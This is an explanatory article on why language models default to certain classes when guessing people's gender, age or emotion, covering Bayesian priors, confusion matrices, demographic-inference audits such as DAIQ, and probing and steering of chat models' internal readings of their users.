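# Why language models default to certain categories when they classify gender, age and emotion

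## How a classifier chooses when the evidence is weak

A classifier takes an input and assigns it to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now classify people by gender, age or emotion from a message, a name, a voice recording or a photograph. Often the input doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. An email asking for a refund, for example, could come from almost anyone. Many models then return the same class repeatedly, such as "male" for gender or 35 for age, and this class is called the model's default category.

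Some users ask a model for a class directly. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of how models label people by name, used a prompt that asked for a "best estimate: Male, Female, or Unknown" for academic authors. Models also supply a class when nobody asks for one. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the open model OLMo 3 write short life stories about workers from only each person's occupation and education. A second model then identified each worker's gender from names, titles and pronouns. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, OLMo wrote about women more often than US workforce figures would suggest.

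The same input can produce a default under one prompt and not under another. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four image-reading models on pictures of workers whose faces and bodies gave no clue to gender. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models used neutral wording almost every time. When asked for a one-word guess, all four called the hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of the images, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

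Unstated assumptions are also harder to establish. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) traced differences in the advice chatbots gave people mainly to what the conversations had been about. Different advice therefore does not necessarily mean that a chatbot took one person for a man and the other for a woman.

Categorical bias here means returning one class more often than the evidence and the true mix of people warrant. The phrase is not an established technical term, and psychologists already use it for people's tendency to remember a colour as closer to a typical red or green than it was. *Interactions Between Visual Working Memory, Attention, and Color Categories* (Wilschut and Mathôt, 2022) reproduced that effect. In machine learning, the related term "label bias" means a model's tendency to favour certain answers whatever the input. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context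 Learning* (2023) estimates it by feeding a model random words and recording which labels it still favours. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes a tendency to favour the most frequent label among the examples in a prompt ("majority label bias") from a tendency to favour label words that were frequent in the training text ("model-intrinsic bias"). The closest published phrase is probably "majority-category defaulting", from *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of what models infer about people from their questions.

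### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose a model labels 1,000 people, of whom 750 are men and 250 are women. A confusion matrix sets out the results by crossing the true class with the class the model returned:

| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 | 160 | 250 |
| Men | 45 | 705 | 750 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The model labels 795 of the 1,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 79.5%. Recall, which many papers call "accuracy for that class", is the share of a class's true members that the model labels correctly. It is 94% for men and 36% for women. Precision is the share of people given a label who truly belong to that class. The model seldom returns "female", and 90 of the 135 people it labels this way are women, a precision of 67%. Precision for "male" is 82% (705 of 865).

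Accuracy hides the gap in recall because it weights each group by its size, and there are three times as many men as women here. A program that always returned "male" would score 75% on these people while finding no women, which is why a constant answer makes a useful baseline. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to infer users' gender from chat logs stripped of everything the users had openly disclosed about themselves. On a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the model reached 0.76, compared with 0.52 for always naming the larger class. The model clearly extracted some information from the text, but it needed on average 21% of a man's messages before its answer was right and stayed right, and 37% of a woman's. Either a lean toward "male" or more distinctive writing by the male users would produce that difference.

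### Priors and likelihood ratios

Two quantities determine how a lean and a piece of evidence combine. The prior is the probability of each class before any evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a cue is if the person belongs to one class than to the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest when written in odds, where a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1:

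posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, illustrate the rule with Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue. In their example, the syndrome affects 1 person in 15,000, and certain eye problems occur in 70% of people who have it and 7% of people who don't. The eye problems are strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, but the posterior odds that someone with them has the syndrome are still only about 1 to 1,500 because the prior odds are so low.

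A language model doesn't store an explicit prior for "male", so the prior has to be estimated from the model's outputs. One way is to feed it random words. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) instead averages the probabilities that a model gives to each class over a batch of unlabelled examples, and calls the result the model's implicit prior. When models sorted customer requests by purpose without training on the task, this average came within about 3 percentage points of the true mix of classes. For the tone of financial news, it put between 17% and 38% of the total probability on the wrong classes. The paper did not test gender, but these results suggest that a model's prior can be accurate for one task and far off for another. The average also reflects any cues that the model misreads, so it only approximates the prior.

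### A worked example

The counts in the confusion matrix above come from an invented case. Every person's writing shows exactly one of five cues, with the probabilities below. The last two columns show the results of Bayes' rule with prior odds of 3 to 1 for male, then with even odds.

| Cue | Among women | Among men | Likelihood ratio, female to male | Probability of female, prior 3 to 1 for male | Probability of female, even prior |
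|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong female | 0.36 | 0.06 | 6 | 67% | 86% |
| Weak female | 0.32 | 0.16 | 2 | 40% | 67% |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Weak male | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1/2 | 14% | 33% |
| Strong male | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1/6 | 5% | 14% |

A classifier still has to turn these probabilities into a label, and it usually returns the most probable class. With the 3-to-1 prior, only the strong female cue raises the probability of "female" above 50%. That cue appears in 36% of women and 6% of men, so recall is 36% for women and 94% for men. With a 1-to-1 prior, the classifier returns "female" on either female cue and picks at random when there is no cue. Recall for women is then 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.05, or 73%, and by symmetry it is also 73% for men.

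Most of the errors occur in the second row. A weak female cue is twice as common among women as among men, so it raises the probability of "female" from 25% to 40%. Because that is still below 50%, the model labels everyone with this cue male, including the nearly one-third of women who show it.

Picking the most probable class exaggerates a slight preference because the output doesn't show how small the preference was. A model that gives "male" a probability of 55% on each of a thousand texts without cues returns "male" a thousand times. With more classes, the preference can be even smaller. If a model gives the age 35 a probability of only 8%, and every other age a little less, it still returns 35 whenever the text is uninformative.

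Chatbots often draw their words at random in proportion to the probabilities, which softens the effect. A 55% lean then yields about 550 answers of "male" in 1,000. The amount of softening depends on a setting called temperature. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that lowering the temperature makes likely words even more likely. For a one-word answer, a temperature of 0.2 raises the odds to the fifth power, so a 55% lean becomes 73% and a 75% lean becomes 99.6%. In the stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected, the female default also grew stronger at lower temperatures.

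This skew does not depend on the choice of five cues. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the case where evidence varies continuously and follows a bell curve for each class. It assumes the best possible classifier, which knows the true prior and weighs every cue correctly. If three quarters of cases belong to one class and the two curves lie half a standard deviation apart, the paper's formula implies that this classifier returns the larger class about 99% of the time. The skew disappears when the classes are equally common.

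### When the lopsided rule is the better one

The 3-to-1 rule is more accurate than the even rule when men make up more than about 64% of the people, even though it may seem less fair. If three quarters of the people are men, the 3-to-1 rule is right 79.5% of the time (0.25 × 36% + 0.75 × 94%) and the even rule 73%. If half are men, the 3-to-1 rule is right only 65% of the time, while the even rule stays at 73%. Leino and colleagues likewise find that any change that reduces the skew of their ideal classifier also reduces its accuracy.

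Whether a default is a mistake therefore depends on the population and on how bad each kind of error is. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that choosing the most probable answer is the right rule when all errors are equally bad. Someone who considers missing a woman more than one and a half times as bad as missing a man should answer "female" on a weak female cue, even if men outnumber women 3 to 1.

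The best guesses about individuals can add up to a poor estimate for a group. In the confusion matrix above, the prior matches the population exactly and each guess is the best available, but the model labels only 13.5% of people female when 25% are women. A researcher who used these labels to estimate the share of women among authors or customers would get just over half the right figure.

### Most common where?

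People often defend a default by saying that the model is only picking the most common class. This claim could mean at least four things, and it may be true in one sense but false in another.

When the evidence is weak, a classifier can default to the most common class in the population. For gender, the world population gives it almost no reason to favor either class, since Pew Research Center puts the surplus of males over females in 2021 at about 44 million, roughly half a percent of humanity. A narrower population can justify a strong prior. Women hold about 5% of American construction jobs, so "male" is a sensible guess for a construction worker in full gear. By the same reasoning, it is a poor guess for a hairdresser. The world population is even less useful for guessing age. The median person was 30 in 2021, but that figure is a poor guide to the age of someone writing to a pension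 fund.

The training text may also matter, and it need not match any population. *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* (2022) measured how similarly English writers use different words. Scientific American reported that, in more than 630 billion words from the web, words such as "person" and "people" were used more like words for men than like words for women. This finding describes word usage, not how many men and women appear in the text. Different counts can also give opposite results within one body of text. In the material used to fine-tune OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found 7.7% more female words than male ones, while mentions of the occupations they studied were mostly male. These findings don't show whether such patterns cause a model's defaults.

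A product's users are another distinct group, and their make-up can change quickly. Among ChatGPT users whose names are typically masculine or feminine, the feminine share rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Over those eighteen months, an unchanged model that assumed its user was a man would have gone from usually right to wrong slightly more often than right. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the feminine share was still above half in the first quarter of 2026. The mix also varies by country. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), feminine names have some of their largest leads in Brazil and Poland, while masculine names dominate in countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh. These are estimates from names, since OpenAI does not collect users' gender.

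Finally, a class can be the most common in the test set, and whoever assembles that set decides the proportion of each class. Accuracy and precision depend on those proportions, but recall does not, as long as the men and women in the set are otherwise typical. The model with recall of 36% for women and 94% for men has an accuracy of 79.5% on a test with three men to every woman and 65% on a balanced one, so two papers could correctly report different accuracies for the same model.

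### Prior-driven and cue-driven errors

A classifier can choose the wrong label in two ways. In a prior-driven error, the default outweighs weak evidence, as it does for the woman with a weak female cue under the 3-to-1 prior. In a cue-driven error, the model reads a cue as evidence for the wrong class. For example, a model that treats formal prose as a sign of a male writer will label a woman who writes formally "male" even under a 1-to-1 prior. The link between formality and men might be real but misleading in her case, or the model might be wrong about the link.

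The worked example contains both kinds of error. With the 3-to-1 prior, the model mislabels 64 of every 100 women. Of these, 22 show a male cue, and the model would also mislabel them at even odds. The other 42 show a weak female cue or no cue, and the model labels them male only because of the prior.

This subtraction is possible in an invented case, but with a real model the confusion matrix alone isn't enough, because misread cues can make the matrix lopsided by themselves. Leino and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which the two classes were equally common, so an ideal classifier would have favored neither. The data included many weak cues that all pointed toward one class. Classifiers trained on few examples gave these cues too much weight and chose that class too often, and the skew shrank as the training data grew.

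Experiments can separate a prior from a cue better than counting can. If a model keeps returning "male" for random words, a prior is the more likely explanation, because random words contain few cues. If changing one detail changes the answer, that detail is a cue. Marin-Llobet and colleagues recoloured the hats in their pictures of construction workers and found that a pink hat cut the lean towards "male" in a model's internal activity by about half.

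The right correction depends on which of these errors the classifier makes. Correcting a wrong prior can fix the labels of women whom the classifier called men by default. It works poorly when the classifier misreads a cue, because a shift large enough to relabel women who write formally would also mislabel many men who write informally as women.

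## Guessing who asked a neutral question

Asking a model who wrote a question that almost anyone could have written can reveal its defaults. *DAIQ* (Demographic Attribute Inference from Questions) did this with 212 questions about everyday matters in education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. A typical one is "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and none identifies the person asking. The paper's second version, from January 2026, covers 18 models, the newest from late 2025.

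The prompt told each model to reason step by step about clues in the question. The model then had to choose between two options for each of five attributes: male or female, White or Black, low or high income, urban or rural, and low or high education. The researchers measured how often a model made a choice:

response rate = questions for which the model names one of the two options ÷ all questions

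The response rate can also be calculated for a single value, such as "female", by counting only the questions that received that value. If a model answers "female" and "urban" for the cruise question and "unknown" for the other three attributes, its response rates for gender, location, "female" and "urban" each rise by 1/212. The rates for "male" and "female" add up to the rate for gender. The researchers treat a low rate as better because they think nothing in the questions supports a guess.

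### Which models guessed, and in which direction

Given a neutral question, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 almost always guessed who had asked it, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini also abstained on nearly everything, so model size doesn't explain the difference. The researchers attribute abstaining mainly to how developers train a model to behave.

The usual guesses were male, White, high income, urban and highly educated. For the last four, the lean was statistically reliable in most models. Gender varied more. The paper gives the number of male and female guesses for three models, and the other two columns follow from the total of 212:

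| Model | Guessed male | Guessed female | No gender named | Response rate for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 157 | 53 | 2 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 105 | 64 | 43 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 82 | 73 | 66% |

Even in this audit, not every model defaulted to "male". GPT-4.1 Mini chose "male" three times as often as "female", but Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "female" more often. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, produced enough "female" guesses for the researchers to analyze, but too few "male" ones.

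The guesses barely changed when the researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 1 or repeated the test. This rules out random sampling as the cause of the skew, but a differently worded prompt might still change the guesses.

### The reasons models gave

The prompt required a reason for every choice. Answers of "male" often had no explanation or a vague one, such as "statistically common", while answers of "female" more often cited a specific role, such as nurse, caregiver, teacher or event planner. In an example from the first version of the audit, Phi-4-mini attributed "What are the best tips for traveling alone?" to a woman, with the explanation that safety concerns lead mostly women to seek such advice.

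The researchers conclude that the models treat men as the norm and women as the exception that needs a reason. A prior toward "male" would produce the same pattern. If a question contained no cue, the model would answer "male" and have no cue to cite. It would answer "female" only when a cue outweighed the prior, and would cite that cue as its reason.

However, many models cited technical vocabulary or an analytical tone as signs of a man, so some "male" guesses were also based on cues. The researchers read and grouped the explanations but did not publish how many guesses of each kind lacked a reason. The reason a model writes may also differ from what produced its answer.

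### Does the guess affect the answer?

A guess matters more if it changes the help a person receives. For the three models in the table, the researchers collected three answers to each question: one that assumed nothing about gender, one for a man and one for a woman. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured the distances between them. They reasoned that if gender played no role, the neutral answer should be equally close to the other two.

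In all six comparisons (three models, each with questions it had guessed were from men and from women), the neutral answer was closer to the one written for the guessed gender. The differences were small. The largest was for GPT-4.1 Mini on questions it attributed to men, where the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female one. The other gaps were 0.01 or 0.02. Cohen's d, which measures the difference relative to the spread of the distances, ranged from 0.04, practically nothing, to 0.49, about medium by convention.

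In GPT-4.1 Mini's answers about the benefits of mutual funds, for example, the neutral and male versions both list features such as diversification and professional management. The female version adds long-term wealth and major financial goals.

The researchers infer that the guessed gender steers the answer, but the topic could produce the same result. A model that associates investing with men might write about funds for a man much as it does for an unspecified reader, and add life goals when told that the reader is a woman. The neutral answer would then be closer to the male version even if the model had not guessed the asker's gender. The same association would lead it to answer "male" when required to guess. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the model's internal representation of the user while keeping the question fixed.

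The distances are also surprisingly large. On the most common scale, cosine distance, 0 means that two texts have the same meaning and 1 means that they are unrelated, yet the published examples have much the same content. The researchers may have used another scale. If the figures are similarities rather than distances, the result would support the opposite conclusion.

Evidence from more ordinary use suggests that any such effect is modest. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* took real conversations with users who had described themselves and added questions about what salary to ask for. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360, while individual conversations could shift the recommendation by up to $20,000.

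*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for unprompted assumptions in a version of Google's Gemma that had a hidden tendency to assume its user was a woman. On 57 real chat prompts chosen as likely to bring out this assumption, it appeared in fewer than 7% of replies, a rate not significantly different from the original Gemma's. A model can therefore have a tendency that seldom shows in its ordinary replies.

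### What the instruction to abstain changed

The researchers also tried a second prompt, which kept the same options but told the model not to rely on stereotypes, generalizations or vague language, and to answer "Unknown" when a question contained no clear clue. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, without any retraining. Most of the remaining guesses were about education, usually "high". Claude 3.5 Haiku also still guessed income and location more than the other models did.

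The effect on income and location is less clear. The paper describes guesses about both as suppressed under either prompt, which conflicts with its finding that models leaned toward high incomes and urban locations under the first prompt.

This test can't show whether the instruction makes models too cautious, because none of the 212 questions contains an explicit clue. A model that always answered "Unknown" would get a perfect score, even if it would also answer "Unknown" to a question beginning "As a mother of two".

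### Is "unknown" the only correct answer?

*DAIQ* treats abstention as the correct response, but its first prompt includes the instruction to "decide on the best options" and doesn't list "unknown" as one. A model that picks "female" for the cruise question is therefore following the prompt, and the response rate partly measures how readily a model follows instructions. GPT-5 abstained almost every time, but it may still have a default that this prompt didn't reveal. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found with images that a forced choice can reveal a default that neutral descriptions don't show.

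Two later studies gave models the same material with and without a way to decline. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 medical cases in which the patient's sex was neither stated nor relevant to the initial diagnosis. They first required an answer of male or female, then allowed the models to abstain:

| Model | "Female" when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed |
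|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

GPT-4o mini chose female most often of the four models when it had to pick a sex, but it never picked one when it could abstain. All four models labeled every psychiatry case female and every cardiology case male, so the 70% average depends partly on which specialties the researchers included.

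In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", which return a probability for each option so that other software can act on the answer. The test included eight phrases in the style of a child's writing, with no cue to the child's gender. When the options were girl, boy and non-binary, Cloudflare's clef-flash answered "girl" 85% of the time and IBM's granite-switch 82%. When "can't tell" was also an option, clef-flash chose it every time, granite-switch 79% of the time, and the other four models at least 92% of the time.

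The same experiment shows how picking the top answer exaggerates a slight preference. Clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 59%, but "girl" made up 89% of its answers that named a girl or a boy. However, the experiment used only eight phrases, and Havinga did not check with human readers that they were neutral.

It is also uncertain whether people would decline to guess. *DAIQ* assumes they would but doesn't test this. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), annotators read 120 social posts with no explicit demographic label and judged that gender could still be inferred in 22 of them (18%). In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 Americans about 316 descriptions of people's appearance and found that 53% were significantly more associated with one gender than with the others. These associations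 don't show that people would be willing to guess, but they do show that wording can suggest a gender without stating it.

The 212 questions probably contain some weak evidence about who asked them too. They come from *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025), a test of disability bias that had GPT-4o invent roles such as doctor and patient and then generated questions for each role. The researchers checked the results by hand, but a question can keep traces of the role behind it, as in "How can teachers make online learning more engaging?" Real groups of users also differ somewhat in the topics they discuss. In one of the conversation collections that *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* analyzed, women were more likely than men to discuss travel. "Female" may therefore be a slightly better guess than "male" for the cruise question, but the evidence is far too weak to justify treating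 the asker as a woman.

Offering only two options limits what the guesses can show. Many people are neither Black nor White, and a model that must choose between the two may answer "White" because White people are far more numerous in the United States. The order of the options could also affect the guesses, since models sometimes favor an option because of its position. The published prompt lists "male", "White" and "urban" before their alternatives. Order can't explain every default, though, because "high" comes second for both income and education.

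No real person asked the questions, so there are no correct answers to compare with the guesses. The audit can measure how often a model returns "male", but not how often that guess is right. It also can't establish categorical bias in the sense used here, because that depends on the true mix of people.

### Later models and real users

Studies of real users can measure accuracy. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* had Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, infer seven attributes from 7,481 conversations. Kimi returned "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often. For gender it scored 58.6 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for always naming the largest group. It also beat that baseline on English proficiency, but not on the other five attributes.

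Defaulting to the most common category can also make a model seem skilled. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed post writers' race correctly 79% of the time, but 79% of the writers were White. Recall was 96% for White writers and close to chance for every other group.

None of these later studies tested 2026 models on the 212 questions. In the closest comparison, *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They showed each model 20 pairs of phrases in the style of a child's writing and asked it to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. One phrase in a pair might mention a doll and the other a Superman figure. They scored how often the answers departed from the stereotype, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

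Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned toward boys, scoring 0.31 on the feminine phrases and 0.01 on the masculine ones. It sometimes guessed that a child with a doll was a boy, but almost never that a child with an action figure was a girl. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 also leaned toward boys. Mistral Small 4 leaned toward girls, with scores of 0.16 and 0.39. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too, but its result was no longer significant once the researchers excluded phrases that stated the child's gender. The other five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant lean.

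Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned toward boys here, whereas the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "female" more often for the neutral questions. The tasks differ too much to show whether the newer model has a different default. Even small changes in a prompt can alter the result. In Havinga's test, a decision model called Jev answered "non-binary" 60% of the time when asked to imagine the writer of a phrase, but 33% when asked who most likely wrote it. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' pronoun choices changed when a prompt included short pieces of context that should have made no difference. The choices shifted substantially, and details such as the gender of a pronoun that referred to someone else became the best predictors of them.

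## What chat models record about their users

A model's guess about its user depends partly on how researchers ask for it. They can avoid this problem by examining the numbers the model computes while it processes a conversation. Several studies have found information about users' gender, age and social class in these numbers.

### Reading and steering with a probe

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or part of a word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one attribute, such as the user's gender, from these activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

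log-odds of male = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant called the intercept. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, +2.75 to 94% and −2.75 to 6%. To train the probe, researchers run the model on conversations with users whose gender they know. They adjust the probe's weights and intercept until the readings match the known genders as closely as possible, and leave the model itself unchanged.

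Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's gender and age from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). They had no real conversations with labeled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write conversations with, for example, "a male" user. They ended each one with the words "I think the gender of this user is", as if the chatbot had begun to answer, and trained the probe on the activations at the last word. On conversations kept out of training, the best gender probe was right 94% of the time and the best age probe 98%.

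An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about gender, but the model might not use it. Steering tests whether it does. A probe's weights define a direction, and adding a multiple of that direction to the activations makes the user look more male or more female to the probe:

new activations = old activations + N × direction

If steering the model along this direction changes the chatbot's answers to match the steered attribute, the model uses something that lies along the direction. Chen and colleagues steered ten of the model's layers while it answered 30 questions for which gender might matter, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then compared the "male" and "female" answers to each question and matched them to the right gender 93% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Steering could also make the chatbot say false things. When asked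 how to get to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

The 93% success rate in steering came from separate probes, which the researchers trained on the end of the user's last message. The probes that read gender most accurately steered the model successfully only 80% of the time.

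### Showing people their own readings

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the readings beside the chat. Nineteen people used it while asking for help with a party outfit, a trip or an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched what participants had said about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. These figures combine the three attributes, so they don't measure how often the probe got gender right for either group.

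The probe classified three of the six women whose conversations ran longer than four turns as men: one who asked for camping ideas, one who said she enjoyed outdoor activities, and one who said she didn't own any dresses. These remarks seem to have caused the errors, although a probe that already leaned toward "male" might have made them too. The researchers warn that the sample is too small to establish a difference between men and women.

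The probe also made an error in the other direction, classifying a man who had said nothing about his gender as a woman, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The classification was wrong, but it matched how the chatbot was treating him. Chen and colleagues saw this several times, which suggests that the probe was detecting something the chatbot used.

### Measuring one cue at a time

In August 2026, an informal experiment applied similar probes to a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, to find out which details of a message change the readings. The experimenter took 48 neutral messages on everyday topics, changed one feature at a time and compared the readings before and after. This produced 520 pairs of messages. Three of the reported gender readings show how a default and a cue combine:

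| Message | Probability of male | Log-odds of male | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 94% | +2.75 | |
| "As a dad of three" | 99.6% | +5.5 | +2.75 |
| "As a mum of three" | 50% | 0 | −2.75 |

The two phrases move the reading equally far in opposite directions. Adding log-odds multiplies odds, so each phrase acts like a cue with a likelihood ratio of about 16. If the reading started at 50%, the father's phrase would move it to 94% male and the mother's to 94% female. But the neutral message already reads as male by about 16 to 1, so the mother's phrase only brings the reading to 50%, which doesn't mean that the probe failed to detect the word "mum".

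Other phrases fit this pattern less well. The probe rated "My husband and I" as 97% male, higher than both the neutral question and "My wife and I" (95%). Most people who write "my husband" are women, so the rating should have fallen. The probe may have responded to the male word "husband" instead of the writer's likely gender. Each rating comes from a single phrase, and the differences are small.

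In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) designed their training prompts so that the probe had to learn which description belonged to the user. Each of the 2,500 prompts in which users described themselves also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbor.

Of the edits tested in the August experiment, adding an emoji had the largest effect on the gender reading relative to random edits. It changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. The direction was consistent partly because the default is male, so few messages started as female and could switch to male. The average shift was only 0.62 in log-odds, which would take a neutral message from 94% male to 89%. The messages that switched must have started closer to 50% or moved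 much farther than average.

One such message asked for advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The model's estimate of the user's gender was 88% male, but adding an emoji changed it to 90% female. The chatbot's reply also focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but steered the activations back toward "male", the focus on anxiety disappeared.

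This demonstration is better evidence than the emoji alone, because the text stayed the same while the internal reading changed. It is still a single example, and an unusual one, because the log-odds moved by about 4.2, nearly seven times the average for emoji. The steering also went well past the starting point, to 99.8% male. A push that strong could have removed the anxious tone for reasons unrelated to gender.

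### Probes that can return "no information"

The probes in the August experiment had to classify every user as male or female. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) added a "no information" class to their probes and trained it on greetings that revealed nothing about the user. They tested the open models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on conversations built from templates. A simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating a gender, age, race or income level, and then asked for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits.

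When the user gave no personal details and mentioned only neutral topics such as bread or watching movies, OLMo's probes continued to return "no information". Llama's largely did too, and they showed almost no default for gender. Age was the main exception. By the end of these conversations, the age probe classified the user as a child about 90% of the time for Llama and almost always for Gemma, compared with 1% for OLMo.

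It is unclear why the reading settled on "child". The researchers trained the probes only on introductions, so six rounds of conversation were unlike anything in the training data. Sentences such as "I often eat bread, it's my favorite food" might also resemble a child's writing.

Stereotyped topics changed the readings. When Gemma's user discussed items that the researchers had linked to women, "female" readings rose from 36% to 93%. Items linked to Asian people raised "Asian" readings from 7% to 99%. The effect was smaller in Llama, where "female" readings rose from almost zero to 20%, and OLMo's probe never returned "female".

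Users who stated their gender were still sometimes misclassified. When a user said she was a woman and then discussed topics associated with men, Llama's probe classified her as male 39% of the time, compared with less than 1% after neutral topics. When a user said he was a man and then discussed topics associated with women, Gemma's probe classified him as female 41% of the time. The chatbots' replies changed much less. In these two situations, replies to prompts such as a request for a story about the user mentioned only the wrong gender 8% to 9% of the time for Gemma and 3% to 6% for Llama.

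Steering toward users' stated gender worked well. For men who discussed topics associated with women, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned only men rose from 46% to 81%. But at the highest steering strength in one example, Gemma did little more than repeat a phrase about a "successful son."

Steering toward "no information" mostly failed to make answers less stereotyped. After topics associated with Hispanic people, for example, it raised the share of Llama's answers that mentioned only that group from 34% to 42%. Gemma's answers about gender, however, did become somewhat less stereotyped. One possible reason steering mostly failed is that the probe had learned to recognize a greeting with no personal details, and adding that signal may not cancel what the model has inferred from later messages.

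### Does the default belong to the model or the probe?

The probe could have created the apparent male default in Llama-3.2-3B, where a neutral message reads as 94% male. Subtracting 2.75 from the probe's intercept would make the neutral message read as 50% male, "dad of three" as 94% and "mum of three" as 6%, without changing the model. The distances between the messages in log-odds would also stay the same, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of cues than about the default.

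A probe without an intercept, as in the formula that Chen and colleagues give, has the same problem. Its dividing line lies where the weighted activations add up to zero, and a neutral message can still fall on either side.

The training conversations may matter even more. A two-way probe learns to separate conversations written for male users from those written for female users, and its training data includes no users whose gender is unclear. If the invented women often mention makeup or motherhood while the invented men have no such typical topics, the probe would classify an ordinary question about cooking pasta as male because it contains no female cues. The male default might then come from the models that wrote the conversations, and using equal numbers of male and female conversations wouldn't prevent it. Neplenbroek and colleagues make the related criticism that the conversations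 Chen and colleagues used mostly conveyed a user's identity through stereotypes.

Their own results make it possible to compare three measures on the same neutral conversations. One is the probe. Another is whether "male" or "female" was the more likely continuation of "I think the gender of this user is". The last is how often the chatbot's answers to questions such as the story request mentioned only men or only women. The figures below follow from the results and differences that the researchers published:

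| Model | Probe: male / female | More likely word: male / female | Answers mentioning only: men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% / 36% | 25% / 76% | 20% / 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | under 1% / under 1% | 0% / 100% | 8% / 18% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2% / 0% | 85% / 16% | 21% / 9% |

A probe can indicate a default that doesn't appear in a chatbot's answers, or miss one that does. Gemma's probe leaned male, but the more likely word was usually "female" and the answers favored neither. The researchers note that Gemma's probe readings became more random as these conversations went on, so the 61% may not be a real preference. The probes for Llama and OLMo returned "no information", yet the more likely words and the answers leaned female for Llama and male for OLMo.

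Some findings don't depend on where a probe's boundary between categories lies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had users mention their occupations and compared the probe's gender readings with the share of women in each job in the United States. For the open model Qwen3 14B, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Changing the probe's intercept would shift the readings for every occupation equally and leave their order intact. The correlation is good evidence that the model associates jobs with genders, but because it doesn't depend on the intercept, it can't show which gender the model assumes when no job is mentioned.

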